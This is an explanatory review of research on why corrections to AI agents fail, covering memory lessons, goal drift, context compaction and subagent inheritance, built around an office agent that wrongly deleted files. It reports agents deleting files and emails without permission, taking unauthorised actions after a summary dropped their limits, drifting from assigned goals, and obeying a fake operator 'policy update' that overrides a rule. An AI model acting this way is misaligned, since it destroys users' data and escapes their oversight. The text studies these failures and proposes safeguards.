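|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons, the usual method | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
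| Add or delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records of solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting lessons helped, while rewriting them did the most damage. This suggests that a user who finds a wrong lesson should have the agent delete it and write a new one rather than revise its notes. Later updates could still damage the new lesson.

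Updates commonly damage a lesson by removing the conditions under which it applies. In one set of simulated household tasks, some required the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 200 updates by a small model, GPT-5-nano, 21 of the 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light targets with the lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved one. In another run, a single update merged 50 lessons into one. The largest of the three models that used this memory completed 37 of 48 tasks before the merger and 24 after it. A correction such as "file old contracts, but never delete them" could lose its second half in the same way.

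A lesson can also keep votes or approval given to an earlier version of it. A system called ExpeL counts votes for each rule, and in one run its top rule ended with 99. The rule started as specific advice about examining one object with another, but was edited into advice to prioritise actions that advance the current subgoal, which applies to almost any task. ExpeL counted each edit as a vote and never reset the total. Similarly, if the office agent's store marked the filing rule as "approved by the user", later edits could change the rule without removing the mark.

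### The page-turning workflow

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues traced bad behaviour to a single saved entry. GPT-5.4-mini read records of 128 successful purchases in a simulated online shop and condensed them into eight workflows. Seven covered ordinary steps, such as searching with the product's main attributes or choosing a size and colour before buying. The eighth was to go to the next page when the first page of search results had no plausible match, and to keep inspecting items until a suitable one appeared.

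This is sensible advice in some cases, and every purchase the model had learned from was successful. But the workflow made a strategy out of turning the page, which is a minor action when browsing. It didn't define "suitable" or say when to give up and try a different search. It also left out picking the best match from the results, a step that other workflows included.

The researchers then removed this one entry and left the other seven unchanged. Two models attempted the same 50 shopping tasks with each version of the memory:

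| | GPT-5.4-mini, all eight workflows | GPT-5.4-mini, without the eighth | GPT-5-mini, all eight workflows | GPT-5-mini, without the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful purchases | 7 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| Page turns | 421 | 181 | 559 | 246 |
| Searches | 81 | 142 | 117 | 183 |
| Product pages opened | 42 | 72 | 70 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of the extra purchases. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in page turns, which fell by a factor of 2.3 with both models. Page-turning was still the most common action after the removal, so the models apparently had some tendency to do it anyway, and the workflow made that tendency much stronger.

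A shopper would have noticed only that the agent rarely bought the right thing. To find the cause, someone had to read the memory and count the agent's actions. The system's own updates didn't fix the problem. After two more passes through the same purchases, the memory had grown to 16 workflows, but the eighth workflow was unchanged.

Removal may have worked well here partly because no later entries were derived from the one removed. The eight workflows added later were variations on the first seven. The test also froze the memory, so the model couldn't write the entry again. By contrast, the notes about tenders and backups are already derived from the 90-day rule.

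### Whether agents follow their own rules

The page-turning workflow clearly influenced the agent, but many saved lessons seem to have little effect. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, first published in January, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with agents' memories to see what the agents relied on. They tested four memory systems on nine sets of tasks. The memories contained raw records (step-by-step transcripts of earlier successful runs), condensed rules drawn from past runs, or both.

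The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied or garbled the condensed rules, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." If the success rate barely changed, they concluded that the agent hadn't really been using that part of its memory.

Agents depended much more on the raw records than on the rules. In a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B, success on household tasks fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when unrelated records replaced one set of the originals, but only to 77.6% when symbols replaced the rules. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the team's own records cut success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changing the rules had only small or inconsistent effects.

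One of the four systems stores only rules, so raw records couldn't have reduced their influence. Removing the rules lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but garbled or irrelevant rules worked nearly as well as the real ones. On some question-answering tasks, neither kind of memory made much difference, probably because the models could rely on their general knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. Condensed rules are often too vague to guide a particular step, models give more weight to the current run than to retrieved advice, and some tasks don't require experience. Measurements inside several Qwen3 models fit the second explanation. The current run had the most influence on the output, the raw records had a moderate influence, and the rules had little.

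Vague lessons can still do harm. In one task, a user asked for the names and prices of Anker chargers in a web shop. An agent with saved lessons saw a page of unrelated products, followed a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without the lessons, the agent found several, priced from $8.99 to $59.99.

For the office agent, these results suggest that a new rule against deletion may do little while the agent can still retrieve transcripts in which it deleted old files and finished the job. The evidence is indirect, mainly because the experiment tested whether garbling a rule affects agents, not whether they obey a clear rule that contradicts their records. The garbled rules were also often still readable, since the printed example only replaces a few words with error codes.

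### Errors that return through old records

Raw records can also bring back a rule that someone has deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. In the office it would work like this:

1. The agent saves the 90-day rule.
2. It deletes files under the rule, and the system records these runs.
3. The user finds the rule and deletes it. The records stay, along with any other rules the agent has drawn from them.
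4. The agent later reviews its records for useful lessons, sees that it has always tidied by deleting old files, and writes the rule again.

The October paper proposes a memory design called anti-persistence, which keeps raw records of tasks and their outcomes but never saves the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few records of similar tasks. It can use them as they are, extract patterns of action or a general plan from the successes, or derive warnings from the failures. It chooses among these according to what has worked on similar tasks. When the task is over, it discards any guidance it wrote.

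Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. Three open-weight models each went through ten rounds of practice and then attempted new tasks. An agent with no memory succeeded on about 41% of the new tasks on average.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Raw records, with temporary guidance (anti-persistence) | 59.9% |
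| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Saved guidance only | 49.0% |
| Raw records and saved guidance | 49.3% |

Adding saved guidance to the records made agents perform worse on average, but the effect depended on the model. Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Coder-Next did worse than with records alone on all three sets of tasks, while Gemma-4-31B did better on two.

A more direct test compared agents that wrote the same kinds of guidance and either discarded it after use or saved it. Agents that discarded it did better in all four comparisons. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarded guidance and 26.7% with saved guidance. For Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

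These results show that saving guidance can do harm, but they don't show that the harm comes from agents reproducing errors. To look for reproduced errors, the researchers flagged a rule as harmful if agents did at least five percentage points worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. However, agents may retrieve a rule and its descendants mainly on hard tasks, which would make them all look harmful. The researchers present the pattern as an association, not as proof of a cause.

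Automatic pruning wouldn't necessarily find a misreading. The study included a version of AutoRefine, which regularly removes the lowest-scoring fifth of its well-tested rules. Scores are based on how often a rule appears in successful runs so, as with TEPA, each successful deletion under the 90-day rule would count in that rule's favour. The version tested beat ordinary saved guidance in one of six settings and did worse in four, though it also differed in how it wrote and retrieved rules.

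### Why an instruction file can have more influence

Agents' neglect of written rules seems to conflict with Xu and Wu's experiment, in which agents followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in most of their choices. The results probably differ partly because the program presents an instruction file as instructions, whereas the prompt in one of Zhao and colleagues' systems presents the rules as experience from similar tasks, for the agent to use "as references".

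The rules also differ in how specific they are. "Use print() for progress messages" specifies which function to use, while many self-written lessons give general advice, such as refining a search that returns unrelated results. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and incorrect procedural rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 40% of the tasks with the correct rules, 20% with the incorrect rules and 23% with no rules. The last two results differ by only about one task, but the improvement with correct rules suggests that agents can use a written rule when it is specific.

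The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Xu and Wu counted whether each choice followed the file, while Zhao and colleagues counted completed tasks. Obeying a rule doesn't always change an agent's success rate, as when two ways of reporting progress both work. In most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the rules and the raw records also came from the same kind of experience and probably agreed, so spoiling the rules removed little information that wasn't also in the records. Xu and Wu, by contrast, deliberately made the file and the code disagree.

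The office user would therefore probably do better to put the correction in the instruction file than to rely on the agent to save it as another lesson. This is a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments compared the two places directly. The correction should also be definite, for example: "Tidying the shared drive means moving documents into the right folders. Never delete a file."

### Correcting the records as well as the rule

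Zhang et al. and Wang et al. both favour keeping raw records, because an agent can return to them when a lesson proves wrong. Claude did this when it corrected the location of a building in its Pokémon notes. But the puzzle records that worked so well for GPT-5.4 contained correct solutions, whereas the office agent's records show it deleting files. The detail that makes a good record useful would make these records persuasive examples of the wrong behaviour.

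It might be better to change the recorded outcome of the deletion runs than to erase their records, because the user needs those records to find out which files to restore. In the anti-persistence design, the agent draws patterns and plans only from successful runs and derives warnings from failed ones. If someone marked the deletion runs as failures, the agent could use them as warnings. The researchers didn't test this as a response to a user's correction, and one of the design's options would still show the agent failed runs, labeled with their outcomes but without any added warning.

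Someone would also have to find all the runs that depended on the misreading. A search for deleted files would find the obvious ones but miss the night when the agent took the archive out of the backup, because the agent deleted nothing in that run.

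## Experiments on long runs: drift and lost corrections

Suppose the office agent accepts the user's correction in week three, spends the afternoon moving documents into the right folders, and continues in the same session for another month. The correction can still stop working. The session contains two weeks of deletions and one afternoon of filing, so the agent may imitate its more frequent past behavior and start deleting again. The program may also compact the session and leave the user's message out of the summary, in which case the agent no longer has the correction.

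The model had probably never applied the withdrawal in the short-dialogue relapses described earlier. In a long run, an agent can apply a correction properly and later stop following it.

### Going back to an assigned goal

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal over a long run. In *Technical Report* (May 2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues published the experiment that many later studies build on. They put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first, assigned it a goal, such as keeping down the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and bought and sold shares. Some shares served the assigned goal and others served a competing one.

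In the version closest to a correction, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then go back to cutting emissions. The researchers arranged for this to happen after a fixed number of steps, up to 64. By then, more than 95% of the portfolio was in profitable, high-emission shares. They then measured the next ten steps with two scores:

- Drift through action compares how much of the available money the agent put into low-emission shares with how much it invested in them during an undisturbed run. If it invested 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2.
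- Drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio was still in high-emission shares than in the undisturbed run.

All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable, with no drift through action in any of 240 runs and only a little drift through inaction after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

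Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Without extra pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought nearly all the right shares but kept more of the wrong ones the longer the profit phase was. The office agent would behave like this if it stopped deleting files but never restored the ones it had already deleted.

### Imitation or distance

Arike and colleagues then tested whether a longer profit phase did more harm because it left the assigned goal tens of thousands of tokens back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell well below its original level, except for Haiku's drift through inaction, and it rose only slightly with length. Distance from the goal alone therefore seems to explain little of the drift.

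The other main candidate explanation for the drift is that agents imitate their own past actions. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had done with a meaningless sentence, so an agent that copied its past would write nonsense and fail to trade. Agents failed more often when the history contained more nonsense, and the models that failed most tended to be the ones that had drifted most in the original test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The test is also limited because copying a meaningless sentence is rather different from continuing a sensible investment policy.

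Swapping histories between the models gave some further support. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a run that Sonnet had started, and Sonnet bought wrong shares for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not significant either.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites a result that is also evidence against length as the main cause. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens, every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the context window was.

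Distance may matter more for prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rules about what not to do lost their effect as a conversation grew, while rules about what to do remained effective. An agent that follows a rule such as "end every message with a date" produces a new example to imitate each time, but an agent that refrains from something produces none. The paper attributes the decay mainly to competition from the growing amount of other text and leaves open how much imitation contributes. On either explanation, the office agent should follow "move documents into the right folders" for longer than "don't delete anything".

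### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation in March with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents' goal was now profit, and for 30 steps they received news and messages from stakeholders urging them to care more about the environment. The newer models showed almost no drift. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

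The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. All the models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have produced a different ranking.

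After GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and failed to switch back fully, only GPT-5.1 consistently removed all drift within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones, as Haiku had done a year earlier.

In the 2025 experiment, what an agent said its goal was gave a fairly good guide to its behaviour. When the researchers asked at the end of the hardest setting, Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs. Many of the newer models named the right goal but still failed to pursue it fully, so a user can learn less by asking them.

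The results were better in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over a drifted run. Qwen3-235B failed to recover fully in both versions of this test, and standard Gemini failed in one. Menon and colleagues think most models recovered mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It may also help that an agent can reorder the whole queue in one step, without selling anything it bought earlier. The shared drive is more like the portfolio, since the effects of the old reading remain until someone reverses them.

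### Correcting an agent that keeps its history

One of Menon and colleagues' tests resembles correcting an agent without clearing its history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal, left the rest of the transcript unchanged, and let the same model continue for ten steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt it, although the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually succeeded.

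Qwen's failure seems to come from the 15 steps of contrary behaviour rather than from a general disregard for the system prompt. In a new session where the system prompt and a user message named opposite goals, only the two GPT models followed the system prompt more often than Qwen did. A developer who tests a corrected instruction only in a new session could therefore miss this failure.

The test was harder than an ordinary correction in two ways. Nobody told the model that its instructions had changed, so it saw a history that didn't fit them. The simulated stakeholders also kept pressing for profit after the change. A user's message such as "tidy never meant deleting" would probably work better, because it gives the agent a clear and recent reason to stop. The silent change is closer to someone editing an instruction file and expecting a running agent to adapt.

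It also helps to say what should happen to the results of the earlier work. GPT-5 mini struggled after taking over a drifted run when its instructions didn't mention the shares it already held. It recovered consistently when it was told that the whole budget, including those shares, had to serve the goal. The extra sentence made little difference to most other models, but it takes almost no effort to add. The office user could write, "File documents from now on, and restore the files you deleted."

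If the agent still reverts to its earlier behavior, the user can start a new session with the correction, the original request and a list of the deleted files, but not the transcript of the deletions. As in the *DynaRev* tests, the restart should keep any work that is still useful. A more capable model won't necessarily help if it receives the whole old transcript.

Another approach is to have a second system watch for drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that checks at the end of a task may find a deviation only after the agent has wasted a lot of work, and that drift is hard to catch earlier because each step looks plausible by itself. The paper trains a separate steering agent to detect and correct drift during the run. The steering agent would need the user's correction too. If it had been given only the 90-day rule, it would treat the office agent's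 filing as drift and steer that agent back to deleting.

### How a program compacts a session

All of this assumes that the agent can still read the correction. In a session that lasts for weeks, the program running the agent will probably have to compact the conversation, perhaps many times. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this, and most other coding agents work in much the same way. Somewhat before the conversation reaches the limit of the context window, the program sends all of it to a language model with a fixed request for a summary, which then replaces the conversation. When the context window fills up again, the program summarises the earlier summary together with the newer work.

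Before writing a summary, Claude Code tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening long tool outputs. Other systems keep only some of the messages, often the most recent ones, instead of writing a summary.

Programs often store the full transcript, but the agent normally works only from the summary, because going back to the transcript for each question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. If a summary leaves out the user's correction, later summaries will usually lack it too, unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

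### When a summary leaves out a rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (June 2026) measured what happens when compaction removes a rule. Each test began with a message that set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a stretch of unrelated work, the program compacted the session. The agent then received a request that it could only fulfil by breaking the rule. The experiment used nine such tasks and seven models.

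No agent broke the rule while it was in view. After a single compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For 81 of the runs, three other models judged whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents obeyed the rule in all 18 runs where a majority of these judges found it in the summary, and broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where the majority did not.

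Chen also separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 runs of each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as the agent | GLM as the agent | Claude as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Every agent did well with GLM's summaries, but even GLM broke the rule in about half the runs when it was given DeepSeek's, so GLM's good record in the main test was mostly due to the summaries it wrote. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. This slightly overstates the result, since the rate of rule-breaking with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent.

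Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to observe anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The user's definition of "tidy" is also specific to one firm, and a model that has lost it has no general reason to avoid deleting old files.

These rates are not a forecast for ordinary use, because Chen deliberately made the summaries very short and ended every run with a request to break the rule. When the maximum summary length rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

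Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested in September whether the harm comes from the lost rule or from shortening the text as such. In one of their tasks, an agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but had to wait for a manager's approval before doing so. Five models attempted this and three similar tasks with different versions of the earlier conversation:

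| What the agent could read | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 0% |
| A summary that kept the limits on what it could do | 0% |
| A summary that left them out | 87% |

Each row covers 100 runs. The 87% is on the high side because the four tasks were among those with the most violations in an earlier experiment, where the average over ten tasks was 62%. Ying and colleagues also deliberately left the rule out of the summaries, so the result shows the effect of losing a rule but not how often rules are lost. Still, the middle row is good evidence that compaction is safe when the rule remains in the summary.

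A lost rule can also go unnoticed for a long time. In a larger experiment, agents without the rule took no unauthorised action until one became available. They then took it in 55% of runs, compared with 9% for agents that still had the rule. The office agent could lose the correction in week four and behave well until it next comes across a folder of old files.

### An agent that deletes emails after compaction

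*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the shared drive case. It was prompted by a reported case in which an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The program compacted the session when it reached 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a short message such as "continue".

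In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the compaction, but it deleted emails without permission afterwards in 30 of them. The summary included the user's condition in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

When the user repeated the condition in the first message after the compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A possible reason is that the summary misstated the task. In one of the failed sessions, the summary omitted the condition and also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. Similarly, if an office agent's summary wrongly began "Task: delete files unopened for 90 days", reminding the agent to file documents wouldn't remove that false description.

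Wang and colleagues then placed 15 conditions in long conversations and had several systems shorten the conversations. On average, only 17% of the conditions survived. Many of the conversations were separate chats on similar topics joined together, so a summariser might sometimes have assumed that a condition from one chat no longer applied in the next. In continuous records of real coding work, where the conditions came from the original requests, the best system still kept only 28.6%.

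Users can make a condition slightly more likely to survive compaction by changing how or when they state it, but none of the changes tested made survival reliable. With one summariser, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the survival rate from 24% to 38% in transcripts of agents using tools. Repeating a condition also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. Conditions stated shortly before compaction usually survived better than those stated at the beginning, though not in the tool-use transcripts.

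### Why corrections are easy to lose

A standard benchmark could miss this problem. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long jobs in October, such as reproducing the results of research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied how soon the program compacted the session, so that some runs had one or two compactions and others had 15 or more. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction.

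The agents also lost some of their instructions during the same runs. The program-building task had three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the agents were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

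Salle and colleagues say the scores stayed steady because the agent's work is on disk. If a summary leaves out half the plan, the agent can open its files and see what it has built and what is missing. But it can't learn from those files that it wasn't allowed to use the internet.

To see what happens when a user steers the agent, they examined 44 real coding sessions and identified 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were very uneven:

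| Kind of instruction | Share that the summary dropped | A similar instruction for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% | "Make a folder for each client" |
| How to work | 35.9% | "Show me a list before you move anything" |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% | "Leave the 2023 tenders where they are" |

A second judging model found more losses overall, 24.5% instead of 19%, but again the smallest share was in descriptions of what to build.

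Users interrupt an agent when it is working in the wrong way or touching something it shouldn't, so their corrections are often about method or limits, such as "Never delete a file." Summaries drop these two kinds of instruction most. Ying and colleagues observe that a summary naturally covers what the agent has finished and what comes next, and can seem complete without any limits.

A correction also tends to exist only in the conversation, because the user usually sends it as a message, even though the original request may be in an instruction file. In Chen's tests, programs that always kept the start of a session preserved the rule every time because the rule came first. Such a program would keep "keep the shared drive tidy" but lose the explanation that came two weeks later.

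It is less clear how often a lost instruction leads to a mistake in everyday work. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped requirements that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). In the program-building task, they broke dropped rules about twice as often as kept ones, but both rates were below 1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Half of the dropped requirements in the coding sessions never came up again, whereas in Chen's test every one did. The danger is greatest for instructions that the agent will certainly need again, such as a rule about old files for an agent that tidies a drive every week.

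### What a summary of limited length can guarantee

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues, writing in August, model compaction as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice reads the whole session and sends Bob at most B bits. Bob must then answer a question using only her message. Alice writes the message without knowing the question, just as a summariser compresses a session before the user asks later questions.

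Computer scientists have long studied the shortest message that lets Bob keep his errors below a given rate, and call its length the one-way communication complexity of the problem. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that lets a model keep its errors below the same rate is exactly this long. The proof is short because the summariser plays Alice's role and the model that reads the summary plays Bob's. Known results about messages therefore also apply to summaries.

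Suppose the drive holds a million files and the user has named 1,000 that the agent must never move. A summary that supports a correct answer about every file has to identify the exact set of 1,000. This takes at least 1,000 × log₂(1,000,000 / 1,000), or about 10,000 bits, however the model words it. A summary with a few sentences about these files can't contain that much information.

This limit applies to any summariser, and real ones may do much worse. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether an item was on the list. Answers based on the summary were hardly better than guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a simple data structure for recording which items belong to a set, made far fewer errors. Their model also covers only one compaction, which is the best case because further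 compactions can only lose more information.

The theory is mostly encouraging for corrections, though, because they are short. "Tidying means filing, and never delete a file" is only eight words, so a summary that omits it had room to include it. A designer can decide in advance that every summary must answer the question "What has the user corrected?", and the answer will take little space. But the agent will need every name on the list of several hundred deleted files to repair the damage, so it should keep that list in a file rather than rely on a summary.

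### Keeping corrections outside the summary

Asking the summariser to be careful isn't enough. Salle and colleagues' request mentioned constraints, and when Wang and colleagues used a more specific request, the summaries still kept fewer than 40% of the conditions in one type of conversation. Compacting earlier helps because summaries of shorter sessions lose less, but the program then has to compact more often. Saving the full transcript to disk and telling the agent where to find it didn't improve scores in Salle and colleagues' tests, and an agent that has forgotten a correction has no particular reason to search for it.

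The methods that worked best all keep the instruction out of the text that gets summarised. Some systems never compact the system prompt. When Chen put the rules there, compaction caused no additional violations, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in an ordinary user message. However, an office user may not be able to edit the system prompt.

Chen proposes "constraint pinning", in which the program stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. This cut violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the conversation. Pinning works only for rules that the program can quote, so if a user only implies a correction, for example by mentioning the auditors, someone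 would need to spell it out first.

Wang and colleagues collect the user's conditions automatically. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message from the user and copies any condition into a separate list, which the program attaches to every summary. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the conditions, depending on the type of conversation. The researchers then gave a model a choice between an action that respected the condition and one that didn't. It chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% without it, which is hardly better than chance.

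The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would never list the office agent's own 90-day rule as a user request. But the published method only adds entries. If the user had asked for deletion in week one and cancelled the request in week three, both instructions could stay on the list and return after every compaction. The list needs a way to withdraw entries, such as the tombstones in Zhu's ReBind.

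A way to withdraw corrections can itself be exploited. In Chen's tests, a message that falsely claimed to be a policy update from the operator led agents to break a pinned rule in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as one that no message in the conversation could override reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that a complete solution needs a separate channel for genuine changes, outside the text that the model reads. For the office agent, this could be a settings page where the user can see, edit or remove the stored corrections.

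None of these tests combined the two problems. In Chen's runs, the agent had followed the rule before the compaction, or at least had no long record of breaking it. The office agent would have both the stored correction and whatever remained of two weeks of deletions. Compaction might help here, because it removes most of the old examples from the agent's context. A user could put the correction in the instruction file, compact the session immediately, and check that the new summary doesn't describe the task as deleting old files.

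## Experiments on delegation: corrections and subagents

Even if the correction remains in the main session, the finance and marketing subagents have their own context windows and may still be deleting files. Whether the correction reaches them depends on when they started and what the parent agent gave them.

### What a subagent inherits

A parent agent can give a subagent the whole conversation, a brief it has written, or only the original request. Anthropic's Claude Code gives forks the whole conversation and other subagents a brief. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.230 to v2.1.232 Major Updates* (2026) dates the version that turned forks on by default to 13 August. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* describes the same choice in the Deep Agents framework, where the brief is the default.

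For the finance subagent, the arrangements would work out like this:

| What the subagent receives | If it started before the correction | If it starts after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | It has the user's request and the parent's case for the 90-day rule | It also has the correction, after two weeks of deletions |
| A written brief | It may have only an order to delete old finance files | It has whatever the parent chose to write about the correction |
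| The original request alone | It has to decide for itself what "tidy" means | It may decide on deletion again, unless the request now includes the correction |

The mistake is hardest to detect from a brief written before the correction. A fork can see that the user asked only for tidiness, but a subagent told to "delete finance files unopened for 90 days" can't tell that this instruction was a guess. A brief written after the correction can be the safest option because it can leave out the old reasoning.

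Putting the correction in the instruction file helps with subagents that start later. Claude Code loads the file for most of them, but not for two built-in types, Explore and Plan. Anthropic advises users to have the parent restate any rule that these two types need.

### The danger-band experiment

A subagent that inherits its parent's conversation avoids repeating work, but it also inherits conclusions that the parent has since dropped. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, measured this trade-off in October. One of their two main tasks involves counting. In the other, the subagent sees a list of purchases and picks the category with the highest total. Suppose the list has $40 and $30 for groceries, and $50, $25 and $40 for dining. Dining has the highest total, but an old note from the parent still names groceries, which led before the last dining entries came in.

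They compared three inheritance policies:

- A subagent that starts fresh sees only the purchases.
- A subagent with a selected handoff sees the purchases and a correct note that dining leads.
- A subagent with full inheritance sees the purchases, the correct note and then between 1 and 32 copies of the outdated note.

The purchases are enough to find the answer under every policy. If a subagent does worse with the notes than without them, the notes must have misled it.

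The main models were four versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter version was tested only on the main tasks. The table shows their accuracy with 32 outdated copies under full inheritance. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Fresh start | Selected handoff | Full inheritance | Chose the outdated answer under full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 45% |
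| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The "danger band" is the range of ability in which a subagent does worse by inheriting everything than by starting fresh. Here only the 1.7B model is in it. The correct note alone raised its accuracy by 31 percentage points, and the outdated copies then lowered it by 50. The outdated copies also hurt the smallest model, but its gain and loss were both about 30 points, so they cancelled out. The 4B model gained 18 points and lost 3.

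More capable models deferred less to the outdated note. With eight copies, the 0.6B model chose the outdated answer in 44% of cases and the 8B model in 1%. Hu and Ramachandran found the same trend on two existing sets of questions about documents. The rate fell from 59% to 24% on MuSiQue, where each answer combines several facts, and from 20% to 3% on the easier HotpotQA.

The harm came from the content of the outdated notes. When neutral text of the same length replaced them, the 1.7B model scored 33 points higher than with a fresh start. Letting the model reason at length before answering didn't remove the harm.

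### How well the data support a band

There is solid evidence that small models defer more to outdated notes, but much weaker evidence that models of medium ability fare worst. With one outdated copy, the 1.7B model did 24 points better than with a fresh start, and the harm became statistically clear only at 32 copies. All of the harm came from adding up purchases, where the model lost 38 points, while it lost none on the counting task.

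Making the counting task easier or harder made the band even less distinct. On the easiest version, the smallest model also lost 13 points by inheriting, so a weak model isn't safe either. The harm also depended on more than how hard a model found the task. Where the 1.7B and 4B models were both right about 86% of the time from a fresh start, full inheritance lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 9 points and raised the 4B model's by 14.

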